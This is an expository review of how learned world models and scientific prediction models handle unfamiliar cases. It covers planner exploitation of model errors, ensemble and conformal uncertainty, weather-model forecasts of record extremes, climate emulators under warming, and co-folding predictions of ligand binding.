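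Engineers can slow the growth of errors by training a model on its own rollouts. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared this with ordinary one-step training on recordings of a walking robot. On episodes left out of training, the one-step model had 5.9 times the error of the rollout-trained model after 368 steps, although it was slightly better at predicting a single step. The noise that Liu and colleagues added to past positions helped their orbit model for a similar reason. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead uses layer normalisation to limit how much the predicted state can change in one step. The prediction's distance from its starting point can then grow at most linearly with the number of steps, which rules out exponential growth but does not make the prediction accurate.

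### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner can choose among 100 actions that are all equally good. The model's estimate of each action's value has an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner chooses the highest one. The average error of the chosen action is

∫ x · 100 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹⁹ dx ≈ 2.5,

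where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. With 1,000 actions it would be about 3.2, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate larger.

The planner loses nothing in that example, because the actions are equally good. It would lose if there were also a familiar action worth 1, which the model estimates exactly, and the 100 others were unfamiliar and worth 0. The planner would almost always choose an unfamiliar action, because the chance that all 100 estimates fall below 1 is about 3 in 100 million. Planners that select the highest estimate therefore tend to favour unfamiliar actions. Researchers call this model exploitation, and an example is the controller that made fireballs vanish in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game.

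*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that, if the set of policies is rich enough, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does or rates them all the same. The two misranked policies may differ by a negligible amount, so exploitability doesn't always matter in practice.

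The paper therefore also asks how far ahead a planner can look without a serious reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to the same event. The model and the environment can't rank two policies in opposite orders by more than c each if the planning horizon is at most

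H = [(1 + c) + √((1 − c)² + 4c/δ)] / 2.

The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one. For c = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. A model a hundred times more accurate allows 101 steps, only about nine times as many. But δ covers states missing from the training data, so an engineer can't calculate a safe horizon from recordings alone. A single state where the model is completely wrong raises δ to 1, which reduces H to 2.

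Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured exploitation in three published latent models. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, sampled new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The predicted outcomes improved throughout the search, but the agent reached the goal in 56% of the problems with the plan from round 11, 39% with the plan from round 30, and 28% when the search was extended to 60 rounds.

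In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so exploitation is common but not inevitable.

Among the tasks that Tian and colleagues studied in detail, exploitation was most severe in the wall task. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, where the agent moved twice as far per action in the video frames as in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal because those data contained the same mistake.

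Limiting every action to the range seen in training helped on the wall task but did not remove the problem. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside that range before the limit was applied, and the limit left the rate of lost problems at 16%. The planner had combined familiar actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly, which is a failure of combinatorial generalisation.

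### Shorter rollouts and new observations

An early remedy was to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced MBPO, in which an agent collects real experience and then trains on model rollouts that start from states it has visited. Even single-step rollouts sped up learning considerably. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refined the method by adjusting each rollout's length to how far the model could be trusted there.

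A planner that uses short rollouts can also miss anything that happens after they end. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured this on 16 tasks with a simulated robot arm. Their planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions whose predicted states came closest to a target image. To separate the effect of short rollouts from prediction error, they replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five to twenty steps away. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%, so a better model would hardly have helped.

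The planner failed because being closer to the target after five steps isn't always progress. A gripper may have to move away from an object's destination to pick the object up. When the rollout was long enough to reach the target, the planner could again use the learned model to identify good actions at least twenty steps ahead, despite the model's accumulated errors. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not help a five-step planner identify good actions any further ahead.

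| How the planner pursued a distant goal | Success |
|---|---|
| Planned once, without new observations | 23% |
| Planned again after each new observation | 30% |
| Extended the rollout as far as the goal | 47% |
| Used nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration | 76% |

The best rollout length therefore depends on the model and the task. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer imagined rollouts produced better robot policies over the range it tested. But a comparison model trained with a different method produced badly corrupted predictions by step 100 on all three long tasks shown.

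Replanning from new observations keeps errors from accumulating, since each new rollout starts from the real state, but it can't reverse a mistake such as dropping a glass. In the wall task, a planner that stopped each search after 10 rounds and could replan once solved 88% of the problems.

A more lasting remedy is to retrain the model on what happened when the agent carried out its plans, as MBPO does. This works because the planner selects the overestimated actions, so each trial tends to expose an error that affects its choices. In the example with 100 equally good actions, about half have estimates that are too high. If each trial reveals one action's true value, the planner has to try about 50 actions before it stops overestimating its choice. A real model needs fewer trials if it can apply what it learns to similar actions. But the planner tends to pass over underestimated actions,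 so it may never try the best action if the model underestimates it.

### A penalty for uncertainty

When new trials are dangerous or impossible, a planner can avoid actions that the model is unsure about. *MOPO* (2020) did this by replacing the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's uncertainty and λ determines how cautious the agent is. If u is never too small, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low. This is a guarantee about familiar territory, and an excellent policy that requires unfamiliar states may remain out of reach.

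The earlier example shows the trade-off. The familiar action is worth 1 and has u = 0, and the unfamiliar actions have u = 1. The middle column gives the chance that the planner chooses the familiar action over 100 unfamiliar actions worth 0. The last column gives the chance that it chooses a single unfamiliar action that really is worth 3.

| λ | Avoids 100 bad unfamiliar actions | Accepts one good unfamiliar action |
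|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never | 98% |
| 1 | 10% | 84% |
| 2 | 87% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 16% |

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) found the same trade-off with a four-legged robot. They trained a model on recordings of the robot walking, then trained policies entirely inside the model. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, the policies were too cautious. A value in between worked, and a policy trained this way walked on the real robot. Li and colleagues believe this was the first walking policy learned with a model from recorded data alone. However, the recordings do not determine the right λ, and the difference between the settings became clear only when they ran the policies outside the model.

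Another way to limit exploitation is to give the planner fewer and better candidates. Alrasheed's group started with a robot policy already trained to act from images and instructions. The policy proposed eight actions, and the world model was used to choose among them, which raised the success rate from 65% to 77%. If all the actions are equally good and the model's errors in scoring them are standard normal, the top-scoring action is overestimated by about 1.4 on average when there are eight candidates and by about 2.5 when there are 100. A trained policy is also less likely to propose strange actions.

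### Do ensembles know when they are wrong?

The uncertainty u is usually the spread of predictions across an ensemble of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The models make similar predictions within the support, where the data constrain them, but their predictions diverge outside it.

The method fails when the models share a bias. For example, five ReLU networks trained on part of a parabola will all continue it in nearly the same straight line, and their close agreement would suggest that the prediction was reliable.

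Singh tested the ensemble from the four-legged robot. Its disagreement ranked predictions by reliability very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over 100 steps. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. If the disagreement were an accurate standard deviation and the errors were normally distributed, 68% of the errors would be smaller than it. At 100 steps, only 4.6% were. To correct this, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 for a single step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368.

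A larger λ could compensate for a constant factor, but not for an error that grows with the length of the rollout. Part of the problem was that the ensemble's five members had 89% of their parameters in common, so they could differ only in their last layers. The released code also fed the average prediction back to all five at every step, which kept their rollouts from diverging. When each member continued from its own predictions instead, the share rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh also trained fully separate models, which came closer but still fell short. Singh trained no policy, so it remains unclear how much the understated uncertainty harms the robot's behaviour.

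Latent models can fail in a worse way, because ensemble disagreement can fall while prediction error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent latent model from earlier Dreamer systems on four simulated control tasks. They started rollouts from unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with those from a simulation of the same actions. At first the ensemble's predictions disagreed strongly, as they should. Within a few steps the disagreement fell to the level of familiar states, while the position error kept growing.

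This probably happened because the predicted states drifted back towards states that were common in training, where the ensemble's members agree. The model then made confident predictions about a familiar situation that the real agent was not in. It also overestimated the rewards, perhaps because a trained agent spends most of its time in states where it does well. A penalty λu would help little here, because u is small just when the predicted reward is too high.

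Tian's group found something similar with other measures of unfamiliarity. They tried to tell which plans would fail by measuring how far the predicted final state was from the training data. This worked about as well as guessing, because the planner had selected plans that were predicted to end near the goal, so even the failing ones had predicted final states that looked realistic.

They did better by comparing the predicted states with the planned actions. Their models predict one state for every five actions, so they trained a small network to estimate the sum of the five actions from the states before and after them. They then penalized plans whose actions had a different sum. On the wall task, this raised success from 39% to 76%, compared with 61% for a penalty on ensemble disagreement. But for planners that rarely exploited their models, the penalty didn't significantly improve success,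 and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

An uncertainty signal can also be too sensitive. UNISafe, an existing safety system, treats states where an ensemble's predictions disagree as dangerous. In experiments from *When World Models Lie* (2026), it had the lowest failure rate when conditions changed, but it interrupted a robot arm so often that the arm stalled and left tasks unfinished. The paper's proposed method uses new observations to estimate how wrong the model is in unfamiliar states, so the arm could back away from a vase and then continue.

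Even a signal that detects a failure may disappear while the failure continues. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to handle a loose cable but began pulling on one that was already plugged in. The world model's uncertainty rose quickly, then returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of the camera's view, even though the robot still had not completed its task.

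### Likelihood and conformal intervals

Many world models assign a likelihood, or probability density, to each observation, but using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar observations can fail completely. Nalisnick and colleagues showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) with models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave photographs of house numbers higher likelihoods than the kind of photographs they had been trained on.

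A model can assign higher likelihoods to foreign images than to training images even if it has learned the training distribution perfectly. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 numbers follows a standard normal distribution in training. The log-likelihood of an image x is then a constant minus ½Σxᵢ². For training images, ½Σxᵢ² averages 1,536. If the numbers in foreign images have the same mean but half the standard deviation, it averages 384, so the foreign images have a much higher likelihood. They are closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest but almost no training images lie. A detector could also reject images with unusually high likelihoods, but it would still miss foreign images whose likelihoods are typical of training images.

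Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any model, however inaccurate, to build an interval with a guaranteed probability of containing the true value. Suppose an engineer records the model's largest error in each of nine episodes that were not used for training, and the worst of these is 3 centimetres. If a tenth episode is exchangeable with the nine, meaning that all orderings of the ten are equally likely, it has a one in ten chance of containing the largest error. An interval of 3 centimetres on either side of the prediction therefore has at least a 90% probability of containing the true value throughout the tenth episode.

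Singh used a similar procedure to rescale the robot ensemble's spread separately for each number of steps. Bands meant to contain 68% of outcomes then contained about that share, but at 100 steps, bands meant to contain 95% contained only 84%. The released model's training data may also have included the episodes used in this test. With other models, on episodes that were certainly not in their training data, the rescaled bands were accurate enough in only 72 of 180 checks.

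Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Errors on throws between 1 and 4 metres per second say nothing about a throw at 6, so an interval from those errors has no guarantee there. Planning can break it even if nothing else changes. In the example with 100 equally good actions, an interval of ±1.96 around each estimate contains the true value with 95% probability. But the planner chooses the action with the largest error, and the chance that this error exceeds 1.96 is

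1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

Intervals that are right for 95% of actions are therefore wrong for 92% of the planner's choices. To restore the guarantee, the engineer would have to collect calibration errors from actions the planner chose, and collect them again whenever the planner changed.

### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a related problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

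One example is a simple model of an epidemic. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − γ, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate of recovery. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 and with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, so the two versions fit the early case numbers equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts 15%.

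Researchers found the same effect in large neural networks. They trained groups of networks that differed only in the random seed and had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. The networks differed much more on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs, or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. An engineer who selected a network by its test score would in effect be choosing its behaviour on those cases at random.

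Disagreement among an ensemble's members measures how much the random seed affects the prediction. It doesn't reveal mistakes that all members share, such as those caused by the architecture or by wrong labels in the data.

Later work on world models suggests that ordinary test scores are also a poor guide to planning. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tries to explain a result from an earlier study of three saved versions of a latent model. The versions with more accurate one-step predictions were better at reaching nearby goals, but the least accurate version was the best at reaching distant ones. Success in this environment fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away. The paper attributes the drop to the score the planner optimizes rather than to the model's predictions, which agrees with Alrasheed's experiment with a perfect simulator. So a difference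 in planning success does not always mean that one model has learned the environment better.

Engineers can test the planner and the model together. Tian's group recommends running the planner on about 50 separate problems, executing its plan after every round of the search, and counting how often it loses a solution it had already found. For the ten combinations where they had separate problems, this test sorted the planners into the same two groups, those that needed repair and those that did not. Because the test involves executing plans that may fail, it is much easier to run in a simulator than on a real robot.

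## How do scientific prediction models handle unprecedented cases?

Weather models are easier to test than robots, because researchers can check a forecast against the weather that followed without having to act on it. A learned weather model typically predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in as input. Most train on ERA5, a record of past weather that the European weather centre ECMWF produced by adjusting a physical model to fit observations.

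### Hurricanes stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model can learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that nobody has yet observed. To create artificial gray swans, they trained the model FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly marks the start of Category 3 in ERA5.

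| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | All samples with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, 25% of the total |
| Random | Equally many samples, none with strong storms |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |
| No strong Pacific storms | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |

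The researchers trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they ran 255 forecasts with the networks from each set, starting from slightly different conditions. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full and random sets had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

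The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, the network predicted that it would weaken, much as Kang and colleagues' video models changed a ball's speed to one in their training data. Ordinary scores did not reveal this problem, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones.

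These networks' training data still included pressures this low, from storms outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hPa. But temperature contrasts drive those storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

Removing strong storms from only one ocean in the training data harmed the forecasts much less than removing them all. The networks still predicted that every tested storm in that ocean would strengthen, and many of the forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on everything. This is combinatorial generalisation, because the networks had seen strong storms and had seen that ocean, but not the two together. When all strong storms were removed, the networks had to extrapolate and failed.

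Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Away from the ground, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravitational acceleration and f describes the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre and at 20° latitude, the surface must rise outwards by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. ERA5 satisfies this balance, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, to a similar degree whether or not the network had trained on strong storms.

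The researchers concluded that the missing storms were the main cause of the failure, and that enforcing the balance between wind and pressure might not help. They did not train a network with this constraint, but their doubt is reasonable. The equation relates wind to pressure at a single moment, so a storm that is far too weak can satisfy it perfectly.

### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, while the most for that area in the training data was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 millimetres five days ahead. Many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more, and the researchers proposed that the models had learned from those. They call this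 "translocation", to distinguish it from extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai.

Researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on data in which they had capped the rain from storms similar to Dubai's, but in other places, at 30 millimetres. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. The original forecast therefore depended on rainfall data from other places.

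This experiment is weaker evidence than the hurricane experiment that GraphCast could not have extrapolated. In the hurricane experiment, the researchers removed the strong storms, but here they kept them and changed how much rain they brought. The altered data taught the network that the wettest air brings only 30 millimetres of rain, which would have distorted even a correct rule learned from weaker storms.

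GraphCast also underestimated heavy rain that was within its training range. For five storms that brought 90 to 100 millimetres, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60, though similar storms in training had reached 126. This may be because such storms are rare, or because the model smooths its forecasts. Training penalises a network that places a downpour slightly wrongly both for predicting rain where none fell and for missing the rain that did, so the network can reduce its error by spreading the rain out. A third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimetres for a storm in Dubai five days ahead, but 44 one day ahead. Both forecasts were for the same storm, so its rarity can't explain the difference.

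### Does a broken record reveal a limit?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on many record-breaking events at once. The records are the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017, for each calendar month at each point on a grid covering all land except Antarctica. In 2020, the weather broke heat records 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times, though one heatwave could count at many neighbouring points.

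In average weather, the learned models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. In record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

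However, a shortfall that grows linearly doesn't require a cap. Suppose a day's temperature differs from normal by m + e, where m can be predicted and e can't. Both are normally distributed and independent, with standard deviations of 3°C and 1°C. The forecast with the smallest squared error is m. On days that turn out to be y degrees warmer than normal, m averages

y × 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9y.

Choosing record-breaking days favors days when e, the unpredictable part of the temperature, happened to be high. Even a perfect forecaster is therefore too cool on those days, by an average of 1°C when the day is 10°C above normal and 1.2°C when it is 12°C above.

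Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object to the comparison for a related reason, which is that its learned models estimate the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one of them. But in the example above, a single simulation with its own random e would also average 0.9y, and its individual errors would be larger. Averaging can therefore explain why the learned models were too cool on hot days, but not why HRES did better. When Zhang and colleagues instead selected cases where both forecasts exceeded the record, regardless of the weather that followed, HRES again did better than GraphCast.

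Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. For two newer learned models and ECMWF's physical ensemble from 2022, they counted how often a heat record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, using forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast | Typical error of the average forecast on records |
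|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1°C |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherGen (a version of GenCast) | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9°C |

A simple correction based on past errors removed most of the physical ensemble's misses, so the misses were largely systematic. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. The learned models gave more accurate probabilities. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for a record had an average squared error 24% lower than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the correction reduced the ensemble's error by 14%.

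The result depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the starting conditions of ECMWF's forecasts, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. The learned models lost much of their advantage when measured against ERA5, and their probabilities for records at midnight GMT were worse than the physical ensemble's. They did better again against weather stations, missing 50–52% of records compared with 62–63%.

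These results do not show that the newer models can extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model could predict many local records by translocation, using what it learned from similar weather elsewhere. A harder test would be to predict a temperature higher than any reached in similar weather anywhere.

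### Better positions, but weak winds

The newer models also predict where tropical cyclones will go better than how strong they will be. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 that they could compare, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability density to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did. But both FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

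Part of this bias probably comes from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the models' storm strengths stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on ECMWF's more recent data. Better data can help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as global weather. It predicted storm strength better than HAFS, a specialised physical model with a far finer grid. The database supplied more accurate examples of strong storms, so this improvement does not require extrapolation.

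Researchers could simulate storms that no database contains. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used gradient descent to find small changes to the weather before Hurricane Fiona that would turn Fiona into a storm like Hurricane Sandy. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could serve as training data, but only if they are physically realistic, which is hard to check when nobody has observed one.

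### Why a warmer climate is a harder test

A weather forecast starts from observations and lasts a few days, but a climate simulation runs for decades without new observations, so small errors can accumulate. Suppose a model adds 0.0001°C too much at every six-hour step, and nothing counteracts the error. A ten-day forecast is then off by 0.004°C, which is negligible, but after ten years the simulated atmosphere is about 1.5°C too warm.

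In simulations of a warmer climate, unfamiliar conditions affect the whole globe and persist throughout the run. Since no one has observed that climate, researchers compare learned models with physical ones. In a common test, they raise sea surface temperatures everywhere by 2°C or 4°C and simulate the atmosphere above.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, explain why ACE2, a purely learned emulator, failed this test. With the sea 4°C warmer, the air warmed only slightly over the ocean and cooled over land. The reason is that sea temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together in the training data. For illustration, suppose that every doubling of carbon dioxide came with a sea 3°C warmer. Two rules would then fit equally well:

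air warming = sea warming,

air warming = 3°C × number of carbon dioxide doublings.

A model may learn either of two rules that fit its training data equally well, one that predicts warming from sea temperature and one that predicts it from carbon dioxide. If the sea warms by 4°C and carbon dioxide stays the same, the first rule predicts 4°C of warming and the second predicts none. The training data alone can't determine which prediction is right, because sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together in it and their effects can't be separated.

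Clark and colleagues separated them by intervening in a physical model. They ran nine five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by 1°C a year while the carbon dioxide concentration jumped every 30 days to

X = 2ⁿX₀,

where n was a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ was one, two or four times a recent concentration. A new version of ACE trained partly on these simulations differed from the physical model by only 0.22°C in the test with a 4°C warmer sea. A version trained on the same number of simulated years, but without the random concentrations, did worse, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

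Constraining the model to conserve energy made no clear difference when the sea was 4°C warmer. In another test, where carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, earlier versions of ACE jumped almost immediately to a climate that should have developed slowly. The constraint slowed this jump, but not enough. When training included the random simulations, the response had the right speed, and the model approximately conserved energy even without the constraint. Conservation limits the total energy but doesn't determine how sea temperature and carbon dioxide each affect the air.

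The new model's training simulations already included seas up to about 5°C warmer, so its success does not show that it can extrapolate to unseen temperatures. It also inherits any errors in the physical model. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the atmosphere suddenly changed after 506 years and then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years, so an emulator can be accurate for decades and still fail later.

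### How far a physical core helps

In the hybrid model NeuralGCM, a dynamical core calculates large-scale atmospheric movement from known equations. A neural network adds the effects of processes too small for the grid (*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator*, 2025). It learned these effects from the difference between the core's output and ERA5.

The physical equations in NeuralGCM's core still hold when the air is warmer, but its neural network has to extrapolate. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that NeuralGCM reproduced several well-established effects of warming the sea by 1°C or 2°C, but departed from physical models at 4°C. An analysis of the 2°C case emphasised the core's role in keeping the response realistic. The original paper, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023),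 had reported unrealistic results and a gradual drift at 4°C. It suggests that simulations of warmer climates and a physical treatment of radiation will probably be necessary.

*Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) shows that the range of the training data matters even in a hybrid model, where part of the model is based on physics. A network trained on the present climate failed when the sea was 4°C warmer. Another network, trained only on the warmer climate, worked at the equator in the present climate but failed at the poles, where temperatures were lower than any in its training data.

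The project AIMIP tests eight models, including both purely learned models and hybrids, by giving them the observed sea temperatures since 1979 and then warmer seas. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that several reproduce the main features of the past atmosphere, but some underestimate past warming, and the models disagree when the sea is uniformly warmer. Good results on the past therefore don't establish which model to trust in a warmer climate. The models also leave out carbon dioxide because of concerns about overfitting, as *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) explains. This keeps them from confusing its effect with the sea's, but they also can't predict its direct effect.

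### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that attach to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position on a standard test. But researchers worry that some test cases resemble the training examples too closely.

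In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters and colleagues (2025) altered familiar cases by replacing amino acids in the binding site, or chemical groups on the ligand, so that the ligand and the site should no longer fit or attract each other. For example, if a positive charge in the binding site holds a negatively charged ligand, replacing that charge with a negative one should push the ligand away.

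The models often still put the ligand in the pocket despite electrical repulsion or a lack of space, and they tended to keep it in its original position. They responded somewhat to the changes, in some cases moving the ligand partly out of the pocket. The assumption that a protein binds in the same way as a known protein it closely resembles failed here. It is usually a good assumption, but changing 10 amino acids out of 300 can destroy a binding site while leaving about 97% of the sequence the same.

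A co-folding model returns a position for any ligand it receives, so a predicted position is not necessarily a prediction that the ligand binds. Placing a repelled ligand somewhere is therefore not an error in itself, but placing it where there is no room is. Because the tests altered the inputs and not the training data, they don't show whether examples of failed binding or built-in physical forces would correct the error.

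Chemists can already take a protein structure predicted by a model such as AlphaFold 2 and use a separate, physics-inspired scoring function to judge how well each candidate ligand fits. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites studies in which this method found new ligands in similar numbers and of similar quality whether it used AlphaFold 2 structures or experimental ones. Those studies used proteins with their natural binding sites, so they did not test whether the method would reject a ligand after the pocket had been altered.
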